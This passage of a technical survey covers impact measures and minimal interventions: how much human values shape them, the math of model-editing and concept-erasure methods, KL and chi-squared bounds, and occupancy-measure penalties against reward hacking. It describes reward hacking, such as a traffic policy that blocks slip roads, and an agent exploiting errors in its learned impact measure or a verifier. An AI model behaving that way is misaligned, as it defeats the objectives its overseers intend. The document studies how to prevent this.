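Naiff and Goel give reasons to think that a measure of impact need not fully capture human values. It has to be accurate mainly for low-impact actions, since the agent should avoid the rest anyway. If it overestimates an impact, the agent becomes less useful but no more dangerous. The measure can also rely on features that people do not value for their own sake. The disappearance of the Moon, for example, would signal a huge impact because of its effects on things people do care about. But underestimates remain dangerous, and Naiff and Goel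 acknowledge that a model might learn to exploit errors in its learned measure.

They also expect people to agree more about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would have disagreed about whether invading Poland was right, but both would have considered it momentous. Where people disagree, a cautious designer could treat an action as high-impact if anyone does. How many actions this rule allows depends heavily on how much people agree. If 100 people each independently objected to a random 5 per cent of actions, only 0.6 per cent of actions would remain acceptable to all.

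Information about human priorities can enter a measure at several points. Lindner and colleagues write relative reachability and attainable utility in a common form:

d = Σ wᵢ · f(Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(current)).

Each Vᵢ is the value an agent could attain by one standard, wᵢ is the weight of that standard, and f determines how gains and losses count. A designer can choose the standards, the weights and f to reflect what people want. Krakovna adds on AXRP that preferences can also shape how the world is described when the measure is applied. They may have to, as in Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody may care, unless the bucket held some special kind of water. Krakovna also thinks that keeping a separate term for low impact could make a learned reward function easier for people to interpret.

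Designers do not have to write all these preferences by hand. Lindner and colleagues describe work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which an AI asks a human overseer which features of the environment it may change, choosing the most informative questions. A participant in the thread suggested asking people how different two situations are instead of which is better, but doubted that this would overcome the main difficulties of teaching values.

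Shah, who posed the dilemma, also worked on a method that learns preferences from the state people have left the world in. If a vase stands intact in a busy corridor, people have probably taken care to avoid it. Krakovna pointed to this method in the thread as an existing measure that depends on human values without requiring new human input. However, the method can learn only from what people have been able to affect. It would reveal little about things nobody has had the power to damage, and it could treat a problem people couldn't fix as something they wanted.

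Krakovna also suggested choosing a set of goals that broadly samples what people care about, in the hope that protecting those goals also protects the rest. This needs less information than a complete account of human values. The approach is plausible where goals depend on the same resources, since keeping the air breathable protects many goals at once. It is less convincing for a value that few other goals depend on, such as the survival of a language with a handful of speakers.

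### Whether the argument applies to models

Researchers who change models make similar choices. Dual steering needs a list of word pairs that express the target concept, and it treats every other word as neutral. Suppose steering a model from male to female words makes "nurse" more likely. The increase is part of the intended change if a researcher has paired "nurse" with a stereotypically male occupation, and a side effect otherwise. Park and colleagues also assume that someone has already found a suitable probe, and say it is generally unclear what makes one ideal.

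KL divergence does not take into account what outcomes mean. Suppose a medical model gives a probability of 0.98 to a dose of 5 mg and 0.01 each to 6 mg and 500 mg. Moving 0.05 of the probability from 5 mg to 6 mg gives a divergence of 0.033, with the original model as the first argument. Moving the same amount to 500 mg also gives 0.033, although that dose could kill a patient. Chentsov's theorem gives a strong reason to use the Fisher metric if statistical information is what matters, but it does not show that all errors are equally serious.

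In model editing, a researcher chooses which stored facts to protect. ROME estimates their importance from Wikipedia text, so how strongly it protects a fact depends partly on what Wikipedia's editors chose to write about.

Concept erasure is a partial exception. The map in *LEACE* is the same however the squared change in the activations is weighted, so researchers with different priorities about the weights would make the same edit. The distance is therefore neutral over a wide range of choices, but the whole intervention is not, because researchers' priorities still affect which concept they choose and how they label the examples. For example, a hospital that wants to hide whether patients have chest tubes must also decide whether to preserve information about their diagnoses.

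Preserving everything outside the target is a workable default when editing a language model. The model has a finite vocabulary, and a researcher can compare the edited model with a copy of the original on any chosen text, without outside events affecting the result. An agent that tried to preserve every detail of the world, by contrast, could not act. Even for a model, the default preserves the original's faults as much as its strengths.

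### A weak and a strong conclusion

The arguments support the weak conclusion that any complete specification of a minimal intervention embeds priorities. The example of *LEACE* shows that these priorities are not always in the distance measure. They may be in the target, the reference point, the labels or the data.

To reach the stronger conclusion that no general measure is worth having, critics would have to show that every useful measure needs nearly as much information as a full account of human values, or that one with less cannot prevent enough harm to be worthwhile. The examples of orbits and air molecules show neither. They rule out counting all physical changes equally, but a designer can correct that with far less than a complete theory of what people want. Shah, though sceptical of neutral measures, has made a similar point about AI safety more broadly. Any highly capable AI will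 know something about human values, as GPT-3 already did in 2020, so designers may need some of that knowledge without having to build in all of it.

A measure can also be useful without solving alignment. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* describes uses for an impact measure, including restraining an AI whose goal is only roughly right, testing potentially dangerous systems and limiting the influence of early AIs built for narrow tasks. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* is more pessimistic about using impact measures to specify the right objective or to make a model adopt it, but still argues that understanding impact better could be extremely helpful.

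Turner's original reason for wanting neutrality remains the best argument against relying on a value-laden measure as a safeguard. If an AI learns its goal and its impact measure from the same feedback, one mistake can corrupt both. Learning the measure from separate evidence, such as the state people have left the world in, would reduce that risk but would not help with anything both sources leave out.

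## When the measure alters the intervention and when it does not

The choice of distance measure matters only if another measure would have led to a different intervention. For one common kind of target, even very different measures give the same result. Researchers who edit models disagree about whether a model still works after editing depends more on the measure or on the strength of the penalty, the number λ that multiplies the measured change. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AlphaEdit's projection contributes little and that a plain penalty on the size of each edit contributes most.

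### Why the output weighting disappears

Suppose an editor adds Δ to a weight matrix. The columns of K are the keys for the new facts, and the columns of R are the changes that their values need, so the target constraint is ΔK = R. A fairly general way to measure the edit is

cost = tr(GΔAΔᵀ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix A weights the inputs and G weights the outputs. If A is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of keys, the cost is the average of (Δk)ᵀG(Δk), the squared change in the layer's output with some output directions counting more than others. ROME uses C for A and the identity for G. A researcher who knew that later layers amplify some outputs might expect to improve the edit by changing G.

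*Moir* proves that this would change nothing. If A is invertible and no key is a combination of the others, the cheapest edit for every G is

Δ = R(KᵀA⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀA⁻¹.

Any other edit that meets the target equals this one plus some matrix δ for which δK = 0. Its cost is the cost of Δ, plus the cost of δ, plus a cross term, 2·tr(GΔAδᵀ). But ΔA = R(KᵀA⁻¹K)⁻¹Kᵀ, so the cross term contains Kᵀδᵀ, which is the transpose of δK and therefore zero. The cost of δ is never negative, so no alternative is cheaper. (If G gives some output direction no weight at all, other edits can tie with this one.)

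Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, the key is (2, 1), A has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and both outputs must rise by 1. Each row of the minimal Δ is then (0.154, 0.692), the weighted answer from the two-number example. If the outputs count equally, the edit's squared distance is 1.38. If the second output counts four times as much, the squared distance rises to 3.46, but the minimal edit is the same. The target fixes how much each output must change, so the edit can't shift change from the more heavily weighted output to the other.

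### The same result in concept erasure

The map in *LEACE* is also optimal under every weighting M of the activations' coordinates. When the matrices have full rank, the erasure formula follows from the editing theorem in a few steps, though neither paper mentions this connection.

For activations with zero mean, write the erasure map as P = I + Δ, where I is the identity matrix and Δx is the change in activation x. Let Σ be the covariance of the activations and S the covariance between activations and labels. The average weighted squared change is tr(MΔΣΔᵀ). The erased activations have zero covariance with the labels when PS = 0, which means ΔS = −S. This is the editing problem with M in place of G, Σ in place of A, S in place of K and −S in place of R. Its solution is

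P = I − S(SᵀΣ⁻¹S)⁻¹SᵀΣ⁻¹.

For a binary label, S is the single column σ, and the formula gives the LEACE map. With several classes, the columns of S sum to zero, so a researcher has to leave out one class before using the formula. This loses no information, because the remaining columns determine the missing one.

Both theorems therefore have the same cause: the constraint fixes every output coordinate.

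*LEACE* extends the result to cases where the editor knows the label of every example. The best edit then subtracts the part of the activation that a linear regression on the label predicts. This is the smallest edit, affine or not, that removes the covariance, and it is again the same for every M.

### Where the invariance ends

Steering usually fixes much less. Park and colleagues require a single probe score to reach a chosen value and leave the activation free in every other direction. The equivalent target for a matrix edit is βᵀΔk = b, where β is the probe and b is the required change in its score. The cheapest edit is

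Δ = b · G⁻¹β(A⁻¹k)ᵀ / [(βᵀG⁻¹β)(kᵀA⁻¹k)],

and the output changes by b·G⁻¹β/(βᵀG⁻¹β). G now matters because the edit can reach the same score by changing different outputs. This is why replacing the Fisher metric with the identity changed FishBack's results.

G also matters if the target is a soft penalty instead of a constraint. Suppose an editor minimises ‖Δk − r‖² + λ·tr(GΔAΔᵀ), where r is the wanted change in the output. If G is diagonal with entries gᵢ, output i changes by only a fraction kᵀA⁻¹k/(kᵀA⁻¹k + λgᵢ) of the wanted amount, and this fraction is smaller for outputs with larger gᵢ.

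The table uses the same key and input weights as before and gives the resulting changes in the two outputs.

| Target | Outputs count equally | Second output counts four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Each output must rise by 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| The sum of the outputs must rise by 2 | (1, 1) | (1.6, 0.4) |
| Each output should rise by 1, with a soft penalty (λ = 1) | (0.59, 0.59) | (0.59, 0.27) |

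With λ = 0.01, the last entry would be (0.99, 0.97), so the measure has little effect when the penalty is weak. MEMIT uses a soft penalty, but its formula contains no G because MEMIT weights all outputs equally in both terms, the error on the new facts and the disturbance to the old ones. Any other G would also cancel if the editor applied it to both terms.

The invariance also requires a cost that separates into one weighting for inputs and one for outputs. Suppose instead that the cost weights each entry of the weight matrix separately, with 9 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 9 in the second. If each output must rise by 1, the first row of the best edit is still (0.154, 0.692), but the second becomes (0.486, 0.027). The best edit to each row depends only on the proportions of that row's cost weights, so multiplying them all by the same number would not change it.

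This limits what the erasure theorem implies about KL divergence. *LEACE* describes M as a local approximation to any measure of divergence, including KL. Using a single Fisher matrix for all activations would leave the map unchanged. But the true Fisher metric depends on the model's current probabilities, which vary with the input, so the objective no longer separates and the best map may differ.

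### The input weighting

Unlike G, the input weighting A usually matters even when the constraint fixes every output, as in the two-number example. In erasure, replacing Σ with the identity turns the LEACE map into an orthogonal projection.

The choice of A does not always affect the result. If the key is (1, 0), every diagonal A gives the row (1, 0). A also has no effect when the number of independent keys equals the number of entries in a key, because the constraint then determines the whole matrix. Llama-3.1-8B's keys have 14,336 entries, so a batch of a thousand edits is far too small to meet this condition.

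Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that editors would work better without the covariance matrix C. They studied edits that change several facts about one subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. The edited models could complete statements worded like those used in the edit, but often failed when the prompt was phrased as a question. Rewording a prompt changes the subject's key slightly, and the factor C⁻¹ in the formula amplifies any difference in a direction where stored keys vary little. In the two-number example, adding 0.1 to the key's second entry changes the retrieved value by 0.069 under the weighted edit and by 0.02 under the Euclidean one.

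On Qwen2.5-7B, rewording moved the retrieved value by an average of 26.1 with C and 17.4 with the identity, while the edits could tolerate random shifts of about 23.3. Liu and colleagues also found that keys for different subjects are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.04 in one comparison. They conclude that a Euclidean edit does not affect other subjects, even without C. Their full method, which also finds the new values differently, raised success on instruction-style questions from 75.5 per cent with the best earlier method to 86.7 per cent. The score on unrelated facts barely changed, from 63.8 to 63.3.

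Changing the input weighting reduced the sensitivity to wording by a third, so the result counts against C but doesn't show that the weighting is unimportant. Part of the reduction may come from a change in strength, because the identity and C generally differ in overall size as well as in shape.

A test on unrelated facts may also miss damage to other abilities. *Moir* kept AlphaEdit's procedure but replaced the Wikipedia text used to compute C with text generated by the model being edited. After 20,000 edits, Qwen3-8B solved 79.9 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 10.9 per cent when C came from Wikipedia.

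### FisherEdit's tests of AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit uses C only to build its projection, so the mathematics result is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' claim that the projection contributes little. They base that claim on four observations, mainly from Llama-3-8B.

AlphaEdit's projection matrix is almost the identity, with diagonal entries close to 1 and the others close to zero. Only a few dozen directions have eigenvalues above the method's cutoff, and the matrices look similar in every edited layer of the three models examined. On its own, this is weak evidence that the projection has little effect. A projection that removes 30 of 14,336 directions has an average diagonal entry of 0.998, but those 30 are the directions the stored keys use most.

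In a second, more direct test, Yang and colleagues switched off the projection and kept the penalty λ‖Δ‖² at the same strength. The scores for edit success, rephrased prompts and neighbouring facts almost matched those of the full method over most of the range of λ.

They then kept the projection and varied λ from 0.00001 to 10, which greatly changed all three scores. At the weakest setting, successive edits grew by many orders of magnitude. At 0.0001, their size had large temporary spikes, and from 0.001 upwards it stayed bounded.

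A likely reason is that many keys are similar. Suppose the keys (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) must retrieve 0 and 1. Only the row (0, 100) does this exactly. With λ = 0.01, the best row is about (0.5, 0.5), which is far smaller but retrieves about 0.5 for both keys. The penalty prevents enormous edits but introduces some error.

Finally, they lowered the cutoff so that the projection protected more directions. The edits preserved neighbouring facts better, but edit success and performance on rephrased prompts fell sharply. Some of the protected directions also carry information needed for the new facts. A single AlphaEdit edit makes a fraction p/(p + λ) of the required change, where p is the squared length of the part of the key that lies in the unprotected directions. A stricter projection reduces p, which weakens the edit unless λ falls too.

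*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) addresses this dependence by setting λ separately for each edit. The paper gives AlphaEdit's default λ as 10 and explains it as roughly the average of the per-edit values, but Yang and colleagues give the published value as 1.

### FisherEdit's own penalty

Yang and colleagues conclude that a better penalty should distinguish between weights according to how much they matter. Their method, FisherEdit, drops the projection and minimises

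‖ΔK − R‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + λ·ΣFᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ²,

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. Fᵢⱼ is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to one weight, estimated from 1,000 MMLU exam questions. Apart from a constant, the last term approximates the KL divergence between the original and edited predictions, ignoring interactions between weights.

The formula for each row i of the edit is

δᵢ = rᵢKᵀ(KKᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + λDᵢ)⁻¹,

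where rᵢ is the corresponding row of R and Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix of that row's Fisher weights. The measure can affect this edit in two ways, because the penalty is soft and each row has its own input weights.

Yang and colleagues made about 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Each score below is the mean of edit success, success on rephrased prompts and preservation of neighbouring facts. The last column gives the share of the total Fisher weight held by the top 1 per cent of entries in one edited layer.

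| Model | AlphaEdit, λ = 1 | AlphaEdit, best of four strengths | FisherEdit | Share held by top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 87.73 | 88.54 | 88.83 | 16.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 82.69 | 83.10 | 84.08 | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.84 | 77.32 | 79.21 | 52.6% |

Tuning AlphaEdit's strength reduces FisherEdit's lead to 0.29 points on Llama-3-8B, about the same as the standard deviation between runs with different edit orders (0.28). The lead is still 0.98 points on Olmo and 1.89 on Qwen. It is larger in models with more uneven Fisher weights, as one would expect if the distance measure caused it, but three models are too few to establish the pattern.

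On Olmo, FisherEdit also led AlphaEdit by 3.01 points on a second benchmark, Ripple, and by 0.47 on a third, EVOKE. The time saved may matter more than the higher scores, since preparation took 18 minutes instead of almost 11 hours.

### Separating measure from strength

The best evidence that the measure matters is an experiment on Llama-3-8B in which Yang and colleagues changed the Fisher weights and kept λ at 0.001. The last row of this table comes from their separate tests of AlphaEdit at the same λ.

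| Penalty | Edit success | Rephrased prompts | Neighbouring facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fisher weights | 99.90 | 90.92 | 75.68 | 88.83 |
| Top 10% of weights kept, others set to the median | 99.69 | 91.49 | 74.29 | 88.49 |
| Top 1% set to the median | 99.49 | 90.87 | 74.03 | 88.13 |
| All weights equal | 99.90 | 91.02 | 72.22 | 87.71 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.90 | 90.77 | 74.95 | 88.54 |

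Equal weights barely changed the scores for edit success and rephrased prompts but lowered the score for neighbouring facts by 3.46 points. Random weights lowered all three scores. A few important weights therefore seem to account for much of the benefit. However, setting every weight to 1 also changes the overall strength of the penalty unless the Fisher weights already average 1.

The size of the benefit is uncertain for another reason. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with AlphaEdit using three other edit orders, FisherEdit's average score on neighbouring facts was 73.91, almost the same as AlphaEdit's 73.75. FisherEdit still scored higher overall each time, by 0.76 to 1.03 points, but now mainly because it did better on rephrased prompts.

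The last two rows of the table also weaken the case against the projection. With equal weights, FisherEdit's objective is the same as AlphaEdit's without the projection. At the same λ, AlphaEdit scored 2.73 points higher on neighbouring facts, far more than the variation between its runs. The rows come from separate experiments, so other details may contribute. But two curves that differ by two or three points, about the size of FisherEdit's gain, can appear to overlap on a graph that runs from collapse to near-perfect success.

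These tests also stop at about 1,000 edits, before AlphaEdit's worst failures. Suresh and Hariharan found that the MMLU score under AlphaEdit fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. When Lyu and colleagues updated the projection after each batch, the overlap between the keys of earlier edits and the free directions stayed several orders of magnitude smaller than under AlphaEdit. A projection may therefore matter more over a long series of edits, even if it adds little over a short one.

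Yang and colleagues are right that the strength λ can decide whether a series of edits destroys the model. Once λ is large enough to prevent that, its exact value matters much less. Raising it from 0.001 to 1 changed AlphaEdit's average score by 0.81 points on Llama, 0.41 on Olmo and at most 1.56 on Qwen. Within that range, the choice of measure changes CounterFact scores by a similar amount, and the GSM8K result suggests that it can have a far larger effect on abilities that CounterFact does not test.

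## Whether closeness by one measure implies closeness by another

Researchers who keep one measure of change small usually hope that the others will stay small too. A change to a model's weights alters its activations, the activations alter its output probabilities, and the outputs affect the world over many steps. At each stage, an inequality bounds the change by a constant times the change at the stage before, but the constant can be so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing.

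### From weights to activations

If Δ is the change to a weight matrix and x is the layer's input, the layer's output moves by Δx, and

‖Δx‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ · ‖x‖.

If a weight matrix changes by Δ, its output for a given input shifts by at most the norm of Δ times the length of the input, whether the norm is Frobenius or spectral. Later layers can enlarge this shift. If each of 20 later layers can lengthen it by a factor of 1.5, the limit at the end is about 3,300 times as large. A small change in output doesn't imply a small change in weights, because weights that multiply an input entry that is always zero can change by any amount without affecting the output.

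In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how far single edits moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 text samples. Besides ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, they tested MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight change, and WISE, which stores edits in added parameters. The table gives the average length of the shift.

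| Layer | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | MEND | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.24 | 1.24 | | |
| 10 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | | |
| 15 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 2.64 | | |
| 20 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.71 | | |
| 25 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 3.27 | | |
| 30 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 31 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The averages hide extreme cases. WISE moved activations in layer 31 by only 0.20 on average, but by 70.9 on one sample.

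Ren and colleagues argue that even a short shift can be serious, because activations vary far less in some directions than in others. They divide the shift in each direction by the usual size of the activations in that direction, and call the result R. In layer 5, the usual size is about 0.6 in the strongest direction and about 0.00000001 in the weakest, so a shift of 0.01 gives an R of 0.016 in the strongest direction and more than 900,000 in the weakest. After a single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, R exceeded 1 in at least 4,093 of the 4,096 directions in every layer they report from 5 to 30.

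These measurements need caution because something common to them, rather than the edits, may have produced much of the shift. Three methods that change the weights differently produced the same averages and standard deviations from layer 10 to layer 30. In another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MEND's average shift was 0.46 in layer 29, 7.19 in layer 30 and 0.70 in layer 31. AlphaEdit's was also 7.19 in layer 30. An R above 1 in nearly every direction is also about what comparing activations from two unrelated texts would give.

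The average R is also a poor summary. In layer 5 it was 339, but a single direction contributed 337 of that. Ren and colleagues used the median to test whether R predicts damage over a series of edits. Higher values correlated strongly with less reliable edits for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but only weakly for AlphaEdit (−0.20). Since distortion and damage can both grow with the number of edits, these correlations do not show that one causes the other.

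### Similar weight changes with different effects

In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) compared the size of weight changes with changes in behaviour. They used LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. They fixed A and trained only a small share of the entries in B, chosen either at random or by a short test to find entries with large or consistent gradients.

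The entries of B start at zero, so their length after training measures the total change. Sehanobish and Lovering measured the change in behaviour by how little the model's 25 most probable next tokens before and after training overlapped, averaged over 100 mathematics problems. With reinforcement learning, the randomly chosen weights reached a similar length to the others, but the model's predictions barely changed.

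Training 10,000 random entries barely raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the GSM8K mathematics problems, from 9.5 to 9.8 per cent. Training 10,000 entries with consistent gradients raised it to 64.2 per cent, slightly above the 62.8 per cent for full LoRA. The entries with consistent gradients moved 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as the random ones, a difference much too small to explain the gap in accuracy.

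The reason seems to be that the gradients in reinforcement learning pointed in nearly unrelated directions from one step to the next, so most weights moved without building up a useful change. When the researchers trained the same model on example answers instead, the gradients were much more consistent, and the choice of weights hardly mattered. The model averaged 61.6 per cent over seven benchmarks with randomly chosen weights, compared with 61.9 per cent with weights that had consistent gradients. How well the length of a weight change predicts its effect therefore depends on how the model was trained.

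### From activations to output probabilities, and back

At the last layer, if the longest of the tokens' output embeddings has length M and the activation moves by δ, the KL divergence in either order satisfies

KL ≤ ½ · M² · ‖δ‖².

In the earlier "father" and "mother" example, every embedding has length 1 and adding the probe moved the activation by 1.10, so the limit on the divergence is 0.61 nats. The actual divergence, with the original distribution first, was 0.25 nats. If the embeddings were ten times as long, the limit would be a hundred times as high.

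For an earlier layer, M must also be multiplied by the largest factor by which the later layers can lengthen a shift. With the factor of 3,300 from above, a shift of 0.01 gives a limit of about 550 nats, which is too large to be useful. The Fisher metric avoids this problem by using the actual effect of a small shift instead of the worst possible one, but it is only an approximation.

Ren and colleagues' results on the DeepSeek model show how little the length of a shift can reveal about the output. ROME and AlphaEdit moved the activations by the same average distance in the middle layers. After a single edit, however, the score on unrelated questions was 3.0 for ROME and 13.5 for AlphaEdit, compared with 15.5 before editing. (If the measured shifts come partly from something other than the edits, this comparison is weaker than it looks.)

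Closeness in outputs does not imply closeness in activations. If two models with softmax outputs give identical probabilities for every input, and their activations and embeddings span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's activations into the other's. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can fail completely when the probabilities are only nearly identical.

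The proof uses two models that agree on the most probable answer to every input but rank the other answers differently. Suppose one model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.999 for "cat", 0.0009 for "dog" and 0.0001 for "truck", and the other swaps the last two. The KL divergence between them is only 0.0018 nats, although one model places cats near dogs and the other places them near trucks. Lengthening the output embeddings makes both models more confident and brings the divergence closer to zero, while the activations stay as different as before.

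Nielsen and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, some of which had very different activations despite performing about equally well. They also define a stricter distance, based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and answers. If two models are within ε by this distance, the dissimilarity of their activations is at most 2Dε, where D is the number of entries in an activation. The constant, 2D, is again large. With 4,096 entries, guaranteeing a dissimilarity below 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.00001.

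### From output probabilities to long-run consequences

Suppose a reference policy takes a ruinous action with probability 0.001 at each step, and a new policy takes it with probability 0.01. The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference is

0.01·ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99·ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.014 nats per step.

A small difference between two policies at each step can become a large difference over many steps. If the chance of ruin per step is 0.1 per cent under the reference policy and 1 per cent under the new one, the chance of ruin over 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 per cent, under the reference policy and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, under the new one.

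Pinsker's inequality limits how far apart two distributions can be on the probability of any event:

|P(event) − Q(event)| ≤ √(KL/2).

For one step, the limit on the increase in the chance of ruin is 0.084, well above the actual increase of 0.009. Over independent steps, the total divergence is the per-step divergence multiplied by the number of steps, so 100 steps give 1.41 nats and a limit of 0.84. The actual increase is 0.54, but the limit would also allow near-certain ruin. To use this limit to guarantee that 100 steps add no more than one percentage point to the chance of ruin, a designer would have to keep the divergence at or below 0.000002 nats per step.

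*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of models trained with automatically checked rewards, notes that a tight KL limit guarantees a low probability of exploiting the checker only if that probability is also low under the reference policy.

### Chi-squared divergence

An alternative to KL is chi-squared divergence, the sum over all outcomes of (P − Q)²/Q, where P is the new distribution and Q the reference. For one step of the example it is

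0.009²/0.001 + 0.009²/0.999 = 0.081.

Both measures can be written as averages under the new policy. KL averages the logarithm of P/Q, while chi-squared averages P/Q and subtracts 1. An action that becomes ten times as common is therefore weighted by 2.3 in KL and by 10 in chi-squared. If the reference took the ruinous action only once in a million steps, KL would rise from 0.014 to 0.082, but chi-squared would rise from 0.081 to about 100.

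KL is never more than ln(1 + χ²), so a small chi-squared divergence guarantees a small KL divergence. The reverse does not hold.

Chi-squared also gives a limit on the change in average reward:

|change in average reward| ≤ σ · √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference. If ruin costs 1, σ is 0.0316, and the limit is 0.0316 × 0.285 = 0.009, which is exactly the increase in the average cost per step.

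This precision disappears when a designer compares whole sequences of actions. The quantity 1 + χ² multiplies across independent steps, so 100 steps give a chi-squared of about 2,430. The upper bound on the increase in the probability of ruin is then 14.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't increase by more than 1.

The designer gets more useful numbers in this example by measuring where the policies lead. Suppose ruin is permanent. The table compares the two policies by their actions, whether ruin ever occurs, and the share of the 100 steps that the agent begins in the ruined state.

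| What is compared | Reference | New policy | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruinous action at one step | 0.1% | 1% | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| Ruin within 100 steps | 9.5% | 63.4% | 0.87 | 3.37 |
| Share of steps begun in ruin | 4.8% | 36.6% | 0.49 | 2.22 |

Changing what is compared has a larger effect here than changing the divergence. Comparing time spent in ruin instead of actions multiplies KL by 35, while replacing KL with chi-squared on the actions multiplies the measured divergence by less than 6.

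### Reward hacking and occupancy measures

The last row of the table is a simple case of comparing occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state or state-action pair. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalising the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures to prevent reward hacking.

One definition of reward hacking depends on a reference policy. Under this definition, a proxy reward correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. A policy trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed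 faster while the cars on the slip roads never moved.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)),

where both gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. If r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, a chi-squared of 1.25 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.41. With a chi-squared of 4, the formula gives −0.25, so hacking is possible. If the new policy visits anything that the reference never does, chi-squared is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

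They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give such a guarantee. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Its actions stayed close to the reference policy's, but it pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

The experiments covered traffic, a pandemic, glucose control, a chatbot and a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. For the chatbot, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

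| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | | 9.07 |
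| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. For glucose, switching from actions to occupancy produces nearly all of the improvement, and the choice between KL and chi-squared matters little. For tomatoes, chi-squared has a clear advantage, but only on occupancy measures. The chatbot gives a single response to each prompt, so action and occupancy penalties are equivalent. Its gain from chi-squared, 0.13, is less than the standard deviation between runs under KL (0.27).

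The results are less impressive in practice because the researchers picked the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a designer cannot see, and because even the best penalty in the pandemic simulation achieved only about a fifth of the gain from training on the true reward.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) improved the guarantee by training against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. In the example above, their formula raises the guaranteed gain from 0.41 to 0.50 when chi-squared is 1.25, but still gives −0.24 when it is 4. Their method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' across the environments they tested. Like the earlier method, it gives no protection where the reference policy never visits, because the correlation doesn't constrain rewards there.

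### When no penalty strength works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether an occupancy penalty could even in principle favour the right policy. In each of four gridworlds, they trained a "frozen" policy in a safe version with no opportunity to hack, a "hacking" policy on the flawed reward, and an "oracle" policy on the true reward. The frozen policy served as the reference. They then looked for a penalty strength λ at which the oracle had a higher value of

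flawed reward − λ · distance from the frozen policy

than both of the others.

Suppose the frozen, oracle and hacking policies earn 1, 3 and 10 by the flawed reward, and the oracle and hacking policies are 2 and 4 away from the frozen one. After the penalty, the oracle beats the frozen policy only if the penalty strength λ is below 1, and beats the hacking policy only if λ is above 3.5, so no value of λ works. If the hacking policy were 12 away, any λ between 0.7 and 1 would work. The penalty can therefore succeed only when hacking gains less reward per unit of distance from the frozen policy than good behaviour does.

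The researchers used two methods to turn each trained policy into a random one, and measured distance by KL and by the square root of chi-squared. The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which at least one value of λ worked.

| Random choice of actions | Distance | Moving a box | Absent supervisor | Tomatoes | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours higher-valued actions | Chi-squared | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
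| Favours higher-valued actions | KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action, 5% random | Chi-squared | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
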